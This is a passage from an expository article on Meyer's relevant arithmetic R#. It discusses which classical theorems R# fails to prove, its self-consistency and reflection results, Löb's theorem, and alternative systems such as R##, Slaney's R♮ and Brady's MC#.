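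This covers a great deal of arithmetic. Every equation implies 0 = 0 in R#, so, negating both sides and swapping them, 0 ≠ 0 implies every negated equation. It also implies any disjunction with a negated equation on one side, and putting quantifiers in front makes no difference. The following theorems of PA all have a suitable form:

| Theorem | A form that R# proves |
|---|---|
| √2 is irrational. | x × x ≠ 2 × (y′ × y′) |
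| Positive factors cancel. | x × z′ ≠ y × z′ ∨ x = y |
| There are infinitely many primes. | ∀x∃z(x + z′ ≠ 1 ∧ ∀u∀v(u × v ≠ x + z′ ∨ u = 1 ∨ v = 1)) |
| Every odd prime has a non-residue. | p is not an odd prime, or ∃y∀z∀w(y + p × w ≠ z × z ∧ z × z + p × w ≠ y) |

The last row bears on the harshest published verdict on R#. In *On Not Saying What We Shouldn't Have to Say*, Logan and Leach-Krouse (2021) read QRF as Gauss's theorem that every odd prime has a non-residue. They would tolerate losing an unimportant theorem, but they think any decent theory of arithmetic has to capture this one, so they conclude that "R# is indecent". This goes too far, because R# does prove Gauss's theorem when we state it as a denial, namely that p never divides the difference between y and a square.

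Even QRF has a version that R# proves, namely that for every odd m there is a y such that any number u dividing both m and y − z² is 1. Written out, the condition is that u × v ≠ m, or u does not divide y − z², or u = 1. The statement contains negated equations, so f implies it. R# therefore proves that m and y − z² have no common factor other than 1, but it does not prove that some combination of them equals 1. In PA, the second statement follows from the first by Bézout's lemma. QRF illustrates Meyer's 1976 warning that relevant arithmetic raises the question of "which formal theorems express which intuitive theorems".

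The loss still matters, because number theorists treat the two statements as interchangeable and often need the actual values of a and b. QRF is also not the only example. A similar theorem about cubes says that for every w there is a y such that y − z³ has no common factor with 9w² + 3w + 1, whatever z is. If w is 1, then 9w² + 3w + 1 is 13, and cubes leave only the remainders 0, 1, 5, 8 and 12 modulo 13, so we can take y = 2. In general, every prime factor of 9w² + 3w + 1 leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, and only a third of the nonzero remainders modulo such a prime are cubes. PA proves this theorem in the same positive form as QRF. The theorem is false in the complex numbers, where we can choose w so that 9w² + 3w + 1 = 0 and let z be a cube root of y, and R# does not prove it.

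The sentences that R# can fail to prove in this way are those that f does not imply. They typically assert that certain equations have solutions, and their classical proofs dismiss a case in which 0 is a successor. R# proves many other existence claims directly by induction, such as that quotients and remainders exist, so a sentence's form alone does not determine whether R# proves it.

### How serious is the loss?

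Meyer had expected relevant logic to confirm the accepted theorems, with only an "off chance" that one of them rested on a bad argument. It would be hard to defend R# by claiming that QRF is such a case, because its proof from the Chinese remainder theorem is ordinary number theory and nothing in it looks fallacious. By Meyer's own standard, the proof should yield QRF in a correct formalization, but in R# it yields only "QRF or f".

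Meyer accepted that the result counted against R#. In their 1992 paper, he and Friedman conceded that "simply grafting the first-order Peano postulates into R has failed" and asked whether another relevant way of thinking about numbers would do better. Four years later Meyer called R# "even less satisfactory" than PA as a formal arithmetic.

Later authors differ on how serious the failure of γ is for R#. Ferenz and Ferguson call it "a catastrophic event" for the development of R#, and Logan and Leach-Krouse report relatively little progress towards a replacement in nearly three decades. Ferguson and Priest find it unclear how damaging the result should be, partly because Meyer went on to prove interesting things about R#. Slaney finds the failure disappointing but thinks relevant logicians could perhaps "learn to live with that", and considers the difficulty of extending R# to fractions the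 more serious problem.

Part of the disagreement concerns what R# is for. In *Relevant Arithmetic and Mathematical Pluralism*, Weber (2021) distinguishes between treating R# as one legitimate arithmetic among many and treating it as a rival to PA as the true arithmetic. On the first view, R# can differ from PA without being defective, and it is still useful for studying what follows from a false equation. On the second view, the absence of an elementary truth such as QRF counts heavily against it. Weber thinks that relevant arithmetic is unlikely to describe how mathematicians have reasoned so far, though it might guide a future practice. QRF supports the first part of this judgment, since mathematicians do discard impossible cases in a way that is not valid in R#.

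The quickest way to recover QRF would be to add γ as a rule. Meyer and Restall do this in their own arithmetic but see "no great virtue" in it, since they would rather prove that γ is admissible than impose it. Adding γ to R# would also invalidate the finitary proof that 0 = 1 is not a theorem, because γ does not preserve designated values.

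## What R# can and cannot prove about itself

In the abstract of *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, Meyer claims that R# can prove a sentence expressing its own consistency. Neither of his monographs contains that proof. The typescript of *Arithmetic Formulated Relevantly* ends just as Meyer announces a section on Gödel's second theorem, and the other breaks off in mid-sentence soon after introducing a formula for provability in R#. Their other results still settle most of the question.

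From here on, □A means that A is provable in R#. The sentence at issue is ¬□(0 = 1).

### The consistency proof inside arithmetic

PA can prove ¬□(0 = 1) by repeating the calculation on the two-hour clock:

1. Define a function that computes the value of any formula from its code and the hours assigned to its variables.
2. Show that every axiom of R# has a designated value and that the rules preserve designation.
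3. Conclude by induction on the number of lines that every line of every proof has a designated value.
4. Compute the value of 0 = 1, which is −1. No proof ends with it.

The same plan fails for PA's own consistency. We would have to state in PA that its axioms are true and its rules preserve truth, but Tarski showed that no arithmetical formula defines truth for all arithmetical sentences. On the clock, by contrast, "for all numbers" means "for 0 and for 1", so a simple recursion computes the value of every sentence. Even primitive recursive arithmetic, which Tait identifies with finitary reasoning, can carry out the proof that uses the clock.

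The translation of PA into R# shows that R# proves "¬□(0 = 1) or f". Whether we can drop "or f" depends on how we write □. Meyer's test for sentences without → counts every equation as false, ignores the quantifiers, and applies the ordinary truth tables. If the sentence comes out true, f implies it, so R# proves it whenever PA does. QRF fails the test because it is an equation with quantifiers in front.

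One standard way of writing □ lets R# prove ¬□(0 = 1). In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof, begun by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that polynomial equations can describe any set of numbers that a machine can list. The codes of R#'s theorems form such a set. We can therefore write □A as ∃x₁…∃xₖ(T = U), where T and U are polynomials containing the code of A, and PA can prove that this formula is equivalent to the usual one. ¬□(0 = 1) then means that a particular equation has no solution. The equation counts as false and its negation as true, so R# proves ¬□(0 = 1) outright.

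Meyer chooses a different formula for provability, replacing each equation T = U with "T = U or f". R# and PA prove the same sentences of this kind, so R# again proves that 0 = 1 is unprovable. But this only moves the "or f" inside □.

The choice of formula does matter. Let □\*A be "□A or not-QRF". PA proves QRF, so the two formulas are equivalent in PA. But ¬□\*(0 = 1) implies QRF, which R# does not prove, so R# does not prove ¬□\*(0 = 1) either. Meyer's strictest standard for expressing a set of theorems requires the formula to be true, and provable in R#, for exactly the codes of those theorems. □\* meets that standard as well as □ does. Meyer's claim is therefore correct for some natural formulas, but he never applies his test to the sentence in question, and his standard does not separate the formulas for which the claim holds from those for which it fails.

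### What "not provable" means in R#

R# lacks a finitary guarantee for negated sentences such as ¬□(0 = 1). Written with polynomials, ¬□A means that a particular equation has no solution, and every clock gives such a sentence a designated value, whatever A is. The clocks therefore do not rule out a proof in R# of ¬□(0 = 0), the false claim that 0 = 0 is not provable.

If R# contained a contradiction, it would prove f, and f implies ¬□A for every A. R# would then prove that each of its own theorems is unprovable. Its proof of ¬□(0 = 1) is therefore no evidence for someone who doubts that R# is free of contradiction. That person would do better to check the clock calculation directly, and would then not need the formal proof in R#.

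Meyer raises a similar difficulty for PA. He doubts that any sentence of PA expresses PA's consistency, because ¬ in PA does not work exactly as "not" does in English, and he remarks that "no one expects us to be able to prove what we cannot say". But he acknowledges elsewhere in the monograph that ¬ in R# has the same defect. If the objection weakens Gödel's theorem about PA, it also weakens the claim that R# proves its own consistency.

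One might try to avoid ¬ altogether. In *Arithmetic Formulated Relevantly*, Meyer defines several "positive" negations, the first of which replaces "not-A" by A → 0 = 1. On this reading, the unprovability of 0 = 1 becomes □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. R# does not prove this implication, and a clock shows why:

1. Let a be the code of 0 = 1, and let b be the code of some theorem B of R#, chosen so that a and b differ by a number k greater than 1.
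2. On the clock with k hours, a and b are the same hour, so □(0 = 1) and □B have the same value.
3. □B is true and contains no →, so its value is not −1.
4. The value of 0 = 1 is −1, so the implication is not designated.

The argument works for every formula for provability that contains no →. In Meyer's terms, the unprovability of 0 = 1 is a fact in R# but not a law.

### Reflection for equations

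The material version of reflection, □A ⊃ A, does better. The clock argument for all false equations also works inside PA, because the difference between m and n determines which clock to use. PA therefore proves the following general statement, in which □(m = n) is a formula with variables m and n:

**For all m and n, □(m = n) ⊃ m = n.**

This formula means "m = n is not provable, or m = n". It passes Meyer's test because of its first half, so R# proves it too. R# therefore proves, as a single theorem, that every numerical equation provable in R# is true.

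If PA is consistent, it cannot prove the corresponding statement about its own proofs, because Löb's theorem rules out even the case 0 = 1. R# proves □(0 = 1) ⊃ 0 = 1, where □ means provability in R#, but does not prove 0 = 1, so Löb's theorem in its usual form is false of R#.

The failure of γ explains this exception. Löb's argument requires □(A ⊃ B) ⊃ (□A ⊃ □B), which means that the theorems are closed under γ. For R# this is false when A is 0 = 0 and B is QRF.

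The same failure limits the use of the new theorem. If we have proved □(m = n) in R#, we cannot use □(m = n) ⊃ m = n to infer m = n, because that inference is an application of γ. When m = n is false, R# also does not prove □(m = n) → m = n, the version that would allow the inference. The clock argument for 0 = 1 extends to these equations if we choose b so that k is larger than the difference between m and n.

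### Reflection for 0 ≠ 0

If PA is consistent, R# proves neither □f → f nor the weaker material reflection principle □f ⊃ f, where f is the sentence 0 ≠ 0.

1. In either case R# proves "¬□f or f", because a relevant implication implies the material one.
2. PA proves "¬□f or f", because every theorem of R# without → is a theorem of PA.
3. PA proves 0 = 0 and therefore rejects f, so by disjunctive syllogism it proves ¬□f. This says that R# is free of contradiction.
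4. PA also proves that if PA is inconsistent, then R# proves f, since PA can verify the translation of its proofs into R#.
5. From lines 3 and 4, PA proves its own consistency.
6. By Gödel's second theorem PA is then inconsistent, contrary to the assumption.

So R# proves neither reflection for f nor ¬□f. Meyer and Mortensen likewise conclude from Gödel's theorem that R# cannot prove its own negation consistency. Written with polynomials, ¬□f is also a concrete example of Meyer's general result that some equations have no solutions although R# cannot prove that they have none.

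The argument covers every false sentence that f implies, since R# would prove all of them if PA were inconsistent. As a result, R# can rule out proofs of false sums but not proofs that deny correct ones. For example, it proves □(2 + 2 = 5) ⊃ 2 + 2 = 5, but it does not prove □(2 + 2 ≠ 4) ⊃ 2 + 2 ≠ 4.

### Löb's argument with →

Since Löb's theorem fails for ⊃ in R#, one might hope to escape it for → as well. Löb's argument does not need γ, however, if we restate it with relevant implication. It then requires four conditions:

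- if R# proves A, it proves □A;
- R# proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B);
- R# proves □A → □□A;
- for each A there is a sentence S such that R# proves both S → (□S → A) and (□S → A) → S.

Suppose that these conditions hold and that R# proves □A → A. Then:

1. □S → □(□S → A) (from S → (□S → A), by the first two conditions)
2. □(□S → A) → (□□S → □A) (the second condition)
3. □S → (□□S → □A) (chaining lines 1 and 2)
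4. □S → (□S → □A) (from line 3, since □S → □□S)
5. □S → □A (contraction)
6. □S → A (from line 5, since □A → A)
7. S (from line 6, since (□S → A) → S)
8. □S (from line 7, by the first condition)
9. A (modus ponens, from lines 6 and 8)

R allows every step, including contraction at line 5, without which the argument would stop at line 4.

The first condition holds in R#, because if A has a proof, R# can verify the corresponding solution of the polynomial equation by calculation. It is not obvious that the others hold. They involve functions on codes, such as the function that joins two proofs into one. As with powers of 2, R# may be unable to prove by a relevant implication that such a function has only one value. Meyer constructs self-referring sentences for R#, but he shows only that one sentence is a theorem exactly when another is, while Löb's argument needs implications that R# itself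 proves. Both typescripts end before any discussion of these conditions.

The conditions do hold if we add a harmless clause to □. Let E be ∃x(x′ = 0), which R# refutes, and let □A now mean "the equation for A has a solution, or E". We can then combine one of Meyer's results with a method that Friedman published in 1978 for studying intuitionistic systems:

1. Intuitionistic arithmetic proves the required facts about proofs, for instance that if A → B and A both have proofs, then B has one.
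2. Add "or E" to every equation in such an intuitionistic proof. The axiom that 0 is not a successor, which intuitionists can write as "if x′ = 0, then 0 = 1", becomes "if x′ = 0 or E, then 0 = 1 or E". We no longer need it as an axiom, because x′ = 0 implies E.
3. Meyer shows that R# proves every theorem of intuitionistic arithmetic that does not depend on this axiom, if we read "if A, then B" as (A ∧ 0 = 0) → B.
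4. In the cases we need, A only asserts that certain equations have solutions. Such assertions imply 0 = 0 in R#, so we can omit "∧ 0 = 0".

This gives □A → □□A and (□(A → B) ∧ □A) → □B. The second condition also has a nested form, □(A → B) → (□A → □B). To derive it, let P be □(A → B) and Q be □A. Since Q implies 0 = 0, and 0 = 0 implies P → P, we have Q → (P → P). Swapping the antecedents gives P → (Q → P), so the classical axiom that R rejects holds for these sentences. P → (Q → Q) holds for a similar reason, so we have P → (Q → (P ∧ Q)), and the nested form follows. Treating Gödel's usual construction in the same way gives S.

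With this □, R# proves □A → A only when it proves A. The converse also holds, since □A implies 0 = 0, which implies every theorem. Löb's theorem therefore holds for R# when stated with →, the only one of the two conditionals for which modus ponens always works in R#. Giving up disjunctive syllogism does not let R# prove □A → A for any A it cannot prove.

### Does R# repeal Gödel's second theorem?

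Meyer immediately limits his claim to have repealed Gödel's theorem. He does not dispute Gödel's mathematics, and he expects some readers to feel let down, because "exactly the same barriers" to proving negation consistency exist in R# as in PA. In 1996 he claimed only to have removed much of the theorem's sting and conceded that "Gödel still collects his dues".

Meyer refutes only a loose version of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which he points out Gödel originally formulated for absolute consistency. The loose version says that no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove that one of its sentences is unprovable. R# is a counterexample because it proves ¬□(0 = 1).

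The orthodox reply is that Gödel's theorem concerned classical systems, where the unprovability of 0 = 1 and the unprovability of 0 ≠ 0 are equivalent. In R# they are not equivalent, and the theorem still holds for ¬□f. This reply seems correct and is compatible with what Meyer proved. It leaves open which of the two sentences should be called "consistency", which is the question he wanted to raise.

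R# was not the first system to escape the theorem in this way. Meyer cites Kreisel's observation about logical systems without cut, a rule for using lemmas that works much like γ. Some of these systems have elementary consistency proofs, and the hard part is showing that adding cut yields no new theorems. Meyer replies that logicians see such systems as artificial because they still regard cut as correct, whereas a relevant logician has reasons not to want γ as a basic rule. That reply was stronger when he could still hope that γ was admissible. Friedman's counterexample ended that hope, and the comparison now favors the systems without cut, at least those for which cut is known to add no theorems.

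Ferguson and Priest, who edited the monographs, reasonably urged caution, since talk of repeal encourages readers to expect a proof that R# is free of contradiction.

The dispute over Hilbert's program is about what a consistency proof should guarantee. Meyer distinguishes consistency, a formal property, from reliability, which is how well a system serves its purpose. He objects to the idea that we can show a system to be reliable only by using a less reliable one, so that doubt grows at every step. The clocks show that this idea is wrong for the equations of R#. On Meyer's view, Hilbert overestimated the importance of excluding every contradiction, when a guarantee for elementary arithmetic would have been enough.

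But elementary arithmetic includes more than equations. Someone who can compare rows of strokes understands 9 + 16 ≠ 26 as easily as 9 + 16 = 25, and can understand a general claim that two expressions never have the same value. Hilbert's consistency proof would have guaranteed that no general claim of this kind proved by infinite methods has a counterexample. R# has no such finitary guarantee, because Meyer's results show that R# and PA prove exactly the same claims of the form T ≠ U. For example, a proof in R# that no two positive squares add up to a square would conflict with 9 + 16 = 25, but no clock rules it out.

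## Other systems: the ω-rule, Slaney's R♮ and weaker logics

R## is R# with the ω-rule, which lets one infer ∀xA(x) from A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on. After showing that γ fails in R#, Friedman and Meyer asked whether some effectively axiomatized system (one whose proofs a machine can check) between R# and R## "also admits γ in a natural way". Ferguson and Priest describe the hoped-for system as a "sweet spot", where γ is admissible and a finitary proof still shows that some sentence is not a theorem.

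### A limit on every repair

Gödel's second theorem restricts what anyone could prove about such a system. Let S be any effectively axiomatized system, and suppose that PA proves two things about it:

1. Every theorem of PA is a theorem of S.
2. S does not prove 0 = 1.

PA can then prove that if PA proved 0 = 1, S would prove it too, which line 2 rules out. PA would therefore prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent.

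If PA is consistent, it can therefore verify at most one of the two lines. The same holds for finitary methods, assuming they do not go beyond PA. For R#, line 2 has a finitary proof and line 1 is false.

The limit restricts only what finitary methods can prove. A system may contain PA and still not prove 0 = 1, as is true of PA itself if it is consistent. But if S extends R# and has a finitary proof of line 2, then any proof that S admits γ must use stronger methods, because γ would give S all of PA.

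### R## and the ω-rule

The ω-rule restores every classical theorem that R# misses. Restall (2010), in *Models for Substructural Arithmetics*, notes that for every sentence A without →, a system with this rule proves A or ¬A. In R## it proves whichever is true, as we can show by following the way A is built up:

- R# already proves the true numerical equations and refutes the false ones.
- "Not", "and" and "or" cause no difficulty. If A is false, for example, R## proves ¬A, and hence also ¬A ∨ ¬B, which denies A ∧ B.
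- If ∀xA(x) is true, R## proves every instance A(n), and the ω-rule gives ∀xA(x).
- If ∀xA(x) is false, R## proves ¬A(n) for some n, and ¬∀xA(x) follows.

Proving the quadratic residue formula, for instance, takes two applications of the ω-rule. For a fixed odd m and a suitable y, ordinary calculation verifies the equation for each z separately. The first application extends the result to all z, and the second extends it to all m.

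For sentences without →, γ is now immediate, because the theorems of R## among them are exactly the truths. Sentences with → are much harder. Meyer announced the admissibility of γ for them in 1976 and published the proof in 1998. In outline it runs as follows:

1. Suppose that A and ¬A ∨ C are theorems of R## but C is not.
2. Extend R## to a theory T that still lacks C and that contains at least one side of every disjunction in it. The ω-rule ensures that if T lacks a general statement, it also lacks some instance of it.
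3. T may contain contradictions, so cut it down to a smaller theory, TR. A sentence of T stays in TR only if it also meets the ordinary truth conditions. For example, ¬B stays only if B does not.
4. TR still contains all the theorems of R##, including A and ¬A ∨ C. It must contain ¬A or C, and it cannot contain ¬A, so it contains C.
5. But TR is part of T, which lacks C.

Ferguson and Priest call these methods "infinitary and highly nonconstructive".

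The clocks are also models of R##. If A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are all designated on a clock, then ∀xA(x) is designated too, because its value is the lowest of theirs. Meyer concludes that a "completely elementary argument" shows that R## is consistent.

The calculation is elementary, but calling the result finitary uses Hilbert's term loosely. Finitary proofs deal with lists of formulas that someone could present, and a proof that uses the ω-rule has infinitely many lines, so nobody can present it. R## does not get around the limit either. Neither of the two lines for R## can be stated in PA, because a formula defining the theorems of R## would also define arithmetical truth, and Tarski's theorem rules that out.

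For the same reason, no program can list the theorems of R##, so it is not the system Friedman and Meyer were looking for. It is more useful as a standard for other systems than as a system to reason in.

Restall also doubts that R## deserves the name "true" arithmetic, because it leaves some sentences with → undecided. It proves neither 0 = 2 → 0 = 1 nor its negation, although it proves their disjunction. The clocks rule out a proof of the implication, and the negation is not provable because replacing → with ⊃ would make it false.

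Meyer and Restall responded by changing the logic from R to its relative E. In their theory TE#, ¬A is true exactly when A is not true, and A → B is true only if E with the arithmetical axioms and the ω-rule proves it. So 0 = 2 → 0 = 1 is false and its negation is true. The method does not work for R, where ¬A is equivalent to A → f, because ¬(0 = 2 → 0 = 1) would then be true only if (0 = 2 → 0 = 1) → f were a theorem, and it is not. Restall later built complete extensions of R## by another method. One contains the negation of 0 = 2 → 0 = 3 and another contains the negation of 0 = 3 → 0 = 2, but the method does not produce a single theory that contains both negations.

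### Adding γ as a rule

Adding γ to R# as a rule is an easy answer to Friedman and Meyer's question if we ignore the word "natural". A machine can check proofs in the new system. Since R## is closed under γ, every theorem of the new system is a theorem of R##, so the system lies between R# and R##. It does not prove 0 = 1, because R## does not.

This argument depends on Meyer's infinitary proof, and the limit explains why no finitary argument can replace that proof. PA can verify that R# with γ contains all of PA, so it cannot verify that 0 = 1 is unprovable in R# with γ. The same holds for E#, Meyer and Restall's arithmetic based on E, because E# has γ as a rule.

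A small change reverses the situation. Suppose we allow the step from A and ¬A ∨ B to B only when B has a designated value on the two-hour clock, which is a finite calculation. Then:

- No proof can reach 0 = 1, because the axioms are designated, the old rules preserve designation, and the new rule checks for it. This argument is finitary.
- The check never blocks a step. If A and ¬A ∨ B are theorems of the restricted system, they are theorems of R##, so B is too, and every theorem of R## is designated.

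The restricted system therefore has the same theorems as R# with γ. It admits γ and lies between R# and R##, and there is a finitary proof that 0 = 1 is not one of its theorems. This fits Ferguson and Priest's description of the sweet spot. PA cannot prove that the check never blocks a step, since that would imply PA's consistency.

Few people would accept this as a relevant theory of the numbers. The check is there only to make the consistency proof work and has nothing to do with why B should follow from A and ¬A ∨ B. Solomon Feferman used a similar device in 1960 to describe PA's axioms so that PA proves a sentence expressing its own consistency. Friedman and Meyer's question is therefore difficult only because of the word "natural". A good answer would need axioms that we can defend as principles about numbers and from which the admissibility of γ follows.

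### Adding truths one at a time

A more modest repair is to add missing theorems to R# as we need them. Take the quadratic residue formula in its version for natural numbers:

a(2x + 1) + by + dz² = c(2x + 1) + dy + bz² + 1

On the two-hour clock, 2x + 1 is always 1, so setting a = 1 and b = c = d = 0 makes both sides equal to 1 for all x, y and z. The formula is therefore designated, and R# still does not prove 0 = 1 when the formula is added as an axiom.

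The same method works for any theorem A of PA. If A is true, it has a designated value on every clock, and PA can prove this for each particular A by working through the structure of A. Therefore, for each of its theorems A, PA proves that R# with A added proves no false equation.

PA cannot combine these results into one general statement. If it proved that, for every theorem A of PA, R# with A added does not prove 0 = 1, it would also prove that 0 = 1 is not a theorem of PA, and hence its own consistency. This resembles Mostowski's result about the finite fragments of PA. PA also cannot prove that adding any finite number of such axioms to R# recovers the whole of PA.

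The two-hour clock by itself already contains the whole difficulty:

**PA is consistent if and only if every theorem of PA is designated on the two-hour clock.**

If PA is inconsistent, it proves 0 = 1, which has the value −1. Conversely, suppose that PA proves a sentence A with the value −1. The calculation of this value can be carried out in PA and shows that A is false, so PA also proves ¬A and is inconsistent. It is therefore easy to check that any given theorem of PA does not have the value −1, but proving this for all theorems would also prove that PA is consistent.

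We can also use the test on sentences whose truth is in doubt, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Let a prime be a number other than 1 that is not the product of two numbers other than 1. On the two-hour clock, 0 is prime because "0 is not 0 × 0" has the value 0 and so is designated. Every even number equals 0 + 0 there, so the conjecture is also designated. If the conjecture were false, adding it to PA would let us prove 0 = 1, whereas adding it to R# would produce a contradiction but not 0 = 1.

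### Fractions and the system R♮

Slaney sets three requirements for a theory of fractions. It should allow ordinary reasoning about equality, and it should make a/b = c/d equivalent to a × d = b × c. It should also leave the theory of whole numbers unchanged. No extension of R# can do all of this:

1. 4/6 = 2/3 (a true equation between fractions)
2. 4/6 = 1/1 → 2/3 = 1/1 (replacing equals by equals)
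3. 4 = 6 → 2 = 3 (multiplying out both sides)

Line 3 is a statement about whole numbers that R# does not prove.

One way to avoid the problem is to treat a/b = c/d as an abbreviation for a × d = b × c. This adds nothing to R#, but line 2 then fails, and equality between fractions is no longer transitive.

Another option is to allow the step from a × d = b × c to a/b = c/d but not the reverse implication. Equality then behaves properly, but the clocks are not useful for fractions. On a clock with n hours, 0 = n, so 0/n = n/n, which makes the fractions 0 and 1 equal. Any fraction q equals q × 1, which now equals q × 0, so every fraction equals 0.

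Meyer defended R# against a similar objection in a 2012 paper on "fallacies of division". According to Ferguson and Priest, he argued that some classical theorems about division are elaborate fallacies of relevance. This defence preserves the clock-arithmetic models, but mathematicians would have to give up some of the most routine steps in arithmetic.

Slaney's own proposal, R♮ (read "R natural"), changes the theory of whole numbers instead. It adds one axiom to R#:

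**0 = x′ → 0 = 1**

R# itself proves ∀x(0 ≠ x′), but in some of its models 0 is also a successor. Slaney describes the new axiom as a penalty for making 0 a successor. With this axiom, any false equation between numbers implies every other equation, because 0 = 1 does.

The axiom is equivalent to cancellation, a × x′ = b × x′ → a = b. Cancellation gives the axiom because 0 = x′ can be written as 0 × x′ = 1 × x′, and cancelling x′ leaves 0 = 1. Conversely, if a and b differ, subtraction turns a × x′ = b × x′ into an equation between 0 and a successor. By the axiom, this equation implies 0 = 1, which implies a = b.

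R♮ therefore makes a law out of what Meyer regarded as a mere fact about numbers. His favorite example of an implication that should fail, 0 = 2 → 0 = 1, is an instance of the axiom. R## does not prove this implication, so R♮ is not between R# and R## and does not answer the question as Friedman and Meyer put it.

### How R♮ recovers Peano arithmetic

Slaney proves that γ is admissible in R♮ for sentences without →, so R♮ proves every theorem of PA. The proof starts from a sentence B that R♮ does not prove and extends R♮ to a larger theory that also lacks B. In this theory every sentence without → is equivalent to one of six, including 0 = 0, 0 ≠ 0 and 0 = 1. This simplicity lets Slaney construct a consistent model of R♮ in which B fails, and in such a model γ cannot lead from theorems to B. Whether γ is admissible for all sentences of R♮ is an open question.

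Another, more elementary method converts proofs in PA directly. As before, E is ∃x(x′ = 0), and s < t abbreviates ∃z(s + z′ = t).

1. Take any sentence B without →. Move its negations inwards until they apply only to equations, and then replace each s ≠ t by "s < t or t < s". The result, B⁺, contains no negation. R# proves B⁺ → B, because s < t relevantly implies s ≠ t.
2. If B is a theorem of PA, R# proves B⁺ ∨ E. The proof is like the one for "B or f", with E in the role of f. It works because A⁺ and (¬A)⁺ together always imply E. For example, s = t and s + z′ = t give z′ = 0.
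3. In R♮, E implies 0 = 1, which implies every equation and therefore every sentence built from equations without negation or →. So E implies B⁺.
4. Both sides of B⁺ ∨ E now imply B⁺, so R♮ proves B⁺ and hence B.

In R#, the derivation cannot go past line 2. The new axiom is exactly what we need to rule out the case where 0 is a successor.

Because this conversion is mechanical, PA proves that R♮ contains all of PA. By the limit, if PA is consistent, there is no finitary proof that 0 = 1 is unprovable in R♮. Anyone who trusts PA can still conclude that it is unprovable, because replacing → with ⊃ turns every proof in R♮ into a proof in PA.

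The loss of the clocks also shows this. In a model with finitely many numbers, two different numerals must name the same number, so some equation k = k + n with n > 0 is designated. Subtracting k gives 0 = n, and the axiom then gives 0 = 1, so the only finite model left has a single number.

That model has four truth values, which we can write as 1 to 4 from lowest to highest. All except 1 are designated. Negation exchanges 1 with 4 and 2 with 3, and → follows this table:

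| | B is 1 | B is 2 | B is 3 | B is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A is 1** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **A is 2** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **A is 3** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| **A is 4** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Every equation has the value 2 and every negated equation has the value 3. The implication 0 ≠ 0 → 2 + 2 = 4 therefore has the value 1, so R♮ does not prove it. This is a finitary proof that R♮ is absolutely consistent. But false equations such as 0 = 1 also have the value 2, so the model does not rule out any of them. The proof for R♮ therefore provides very little of the guarantee about calculations that Meyer's proof gives.

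### Brady's proof of negation consistency

Brady weakens the logic instead of adding axioms and claims a stronger kind of consistency than Meyer could prove for R#. The system, called MC# in *The Consistency of Arithmetic, Based on a Logic of Meaning Containment* (Brady 2012), replaces R#'s implications between equations with rules and accepts "A or not-A" as an axiom only for equations. It also drops the principle that leads from ∀x(A ∨ B) to A ∨ ∀xB, where x does not occur in A.

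The consistency proof gives each sentence A two values, v(A) and v\*(A). Roughly, v(A) = T means A is asserted, and v\*(A) = T means A is not denied.

- For a numerical equation, both values are T if MC# proves it and F otherwise.
- v(¬A) is T exactly when v\*(A) is F, and v\*(¬A) is T exactly when v(A) is F.
- "And" and "or" follow the usual truth tables for each value separately.
- v(∀xA(x)) is T when v(A(n)) is T for every n, and v\*(∀xA(x)) is F when v\*(A(n)) is F for some n.
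- v(A → B) is T when MC# proves A → B and neither v nor v\* leads from T for A to F for B. v\*(A → B) is always T.

The argument then has four steps:

1. MC# proves or refutes each numerical equation by calculation. Meyer's clocks show that it does not prove any equation of the form 0 = m′, and it follows that it proves no false equation.
2. If MC# proves A, then v(A) = T. If it proves ¬A, then v\*(A) = F.
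3. If v(A) = T, then v\*(A) = T. This follows from the clauses by induction on the way A is built up.
4. If MC# proved both A and ¬A, then v\*(A) would be both T and F.

Brady also argues for the converse of step 2, that MC# proves every A with v(A) = T. MC# would then prove a disjunction only when it proves one of the two sides, and γ would follow. If MC# proves ¬A and A ∨ B, it proves at least one of A and B, and since it is consistent it does not prove A, so it proves B. Meyer had hoped to argue in the other direction, from γ to consistency.

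MC# does not prove excluded middle for all sentences with quantifiers, and it lacks the unrestricted principle that if some number has a property, there is a least such number. Brady nevertheless works through the number theory chapter of Elliott Mendelson's textbook, up to the existence of unique quotients and remainders, and recovers nearly all of it, though some results hold only as rules. Excluded middle has to be proved separately for "x is less than y" and for "x divides y". Brady also adds powers and factorials, but the clocks cannot model these operations, so step 1 would need a different proof.

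MC# does not contradict Gödel because it does not contain PA. Let G again be a sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes. MC# is weaker than PA, so it proves neither G nor ¬G. By Brady's result about disjunctions, it therefore does not prove G ∨ ¬G either. Restoring the principle about ∀ and "or" would extend excluded middle from equations to every sentence without →, which together with γ would give all of PA.

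Lacking excluded middle is not enough to escape Gödel's theorem. Intuitionistic arithmetic lacks it too, but Gödel showed in 1933 how to translate PA into intuitionistic arithmetic, so a finitary consistency proof for intuitionistic arithmetic would give one for PA. His translation uses the intuitionistic "if", which satisfies A → (B → A) and can occur inside other sentences. MC# has no such connective, since its → is much weaker and its rules cannot occur inside sentences.

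Brady's proof is less clearly finitary. The clause for ∀ refers to infinitely many instances, and with several quantifiers it does so at several levels, much as a definition of arithmetical truth does. If we read the clause classically, the converse of step 2 is false. When an equation has no solution, MC# proves the negation of each numerical instance, so v gives the value T to the general statement that the equation has no solution. The converse would make every such statement provable, but if PA is consistent, some true statements of this form are not provable even in PA.

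Brady is aware that classical reasoning about the system causes trouble, so he requires the instances to be "recursively generated" and reasons about MC# in a logic as weak as its own. Anyone who accepts this restriction gets both consistency and γ. The four steps can also be followed classically, but then they resemble the familiar argument that a system is consistent because its axioms are true, which Hilbert would not have counted as finitary.

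### Arithmetic without contraction

Another way to weaken R is to drop contraction. Slaney, Meyer and Restall showed in *Linear Arithmetic Desecsed* (1998) that false equations then never imply true ones; for example, 0 = 1 no longer implies 0 = 0.

Ordinary proofs survive better than one might expect. Slaney (2025), in *On the irrationality of the square root of 2*, proves that a² = 2b² has no solution in positive numbers, using an arithmetic called B# whose logic is much weaker than R. In B#, a = b does not even imply a × c = b × c. The traditional proof uses the assumption a² = 2b² twice, first to show that a is an even number 2x, and then to replace a² by 2b² in a² = 4x². Slaney recovers the contraction this requires from arithmetic itself. Let P be any sentence without negation or →. B# proves P ∨ (P → 0 < 0). Now suppose that P → (P → (Q ∨ 0 < 0)) is a theorem:

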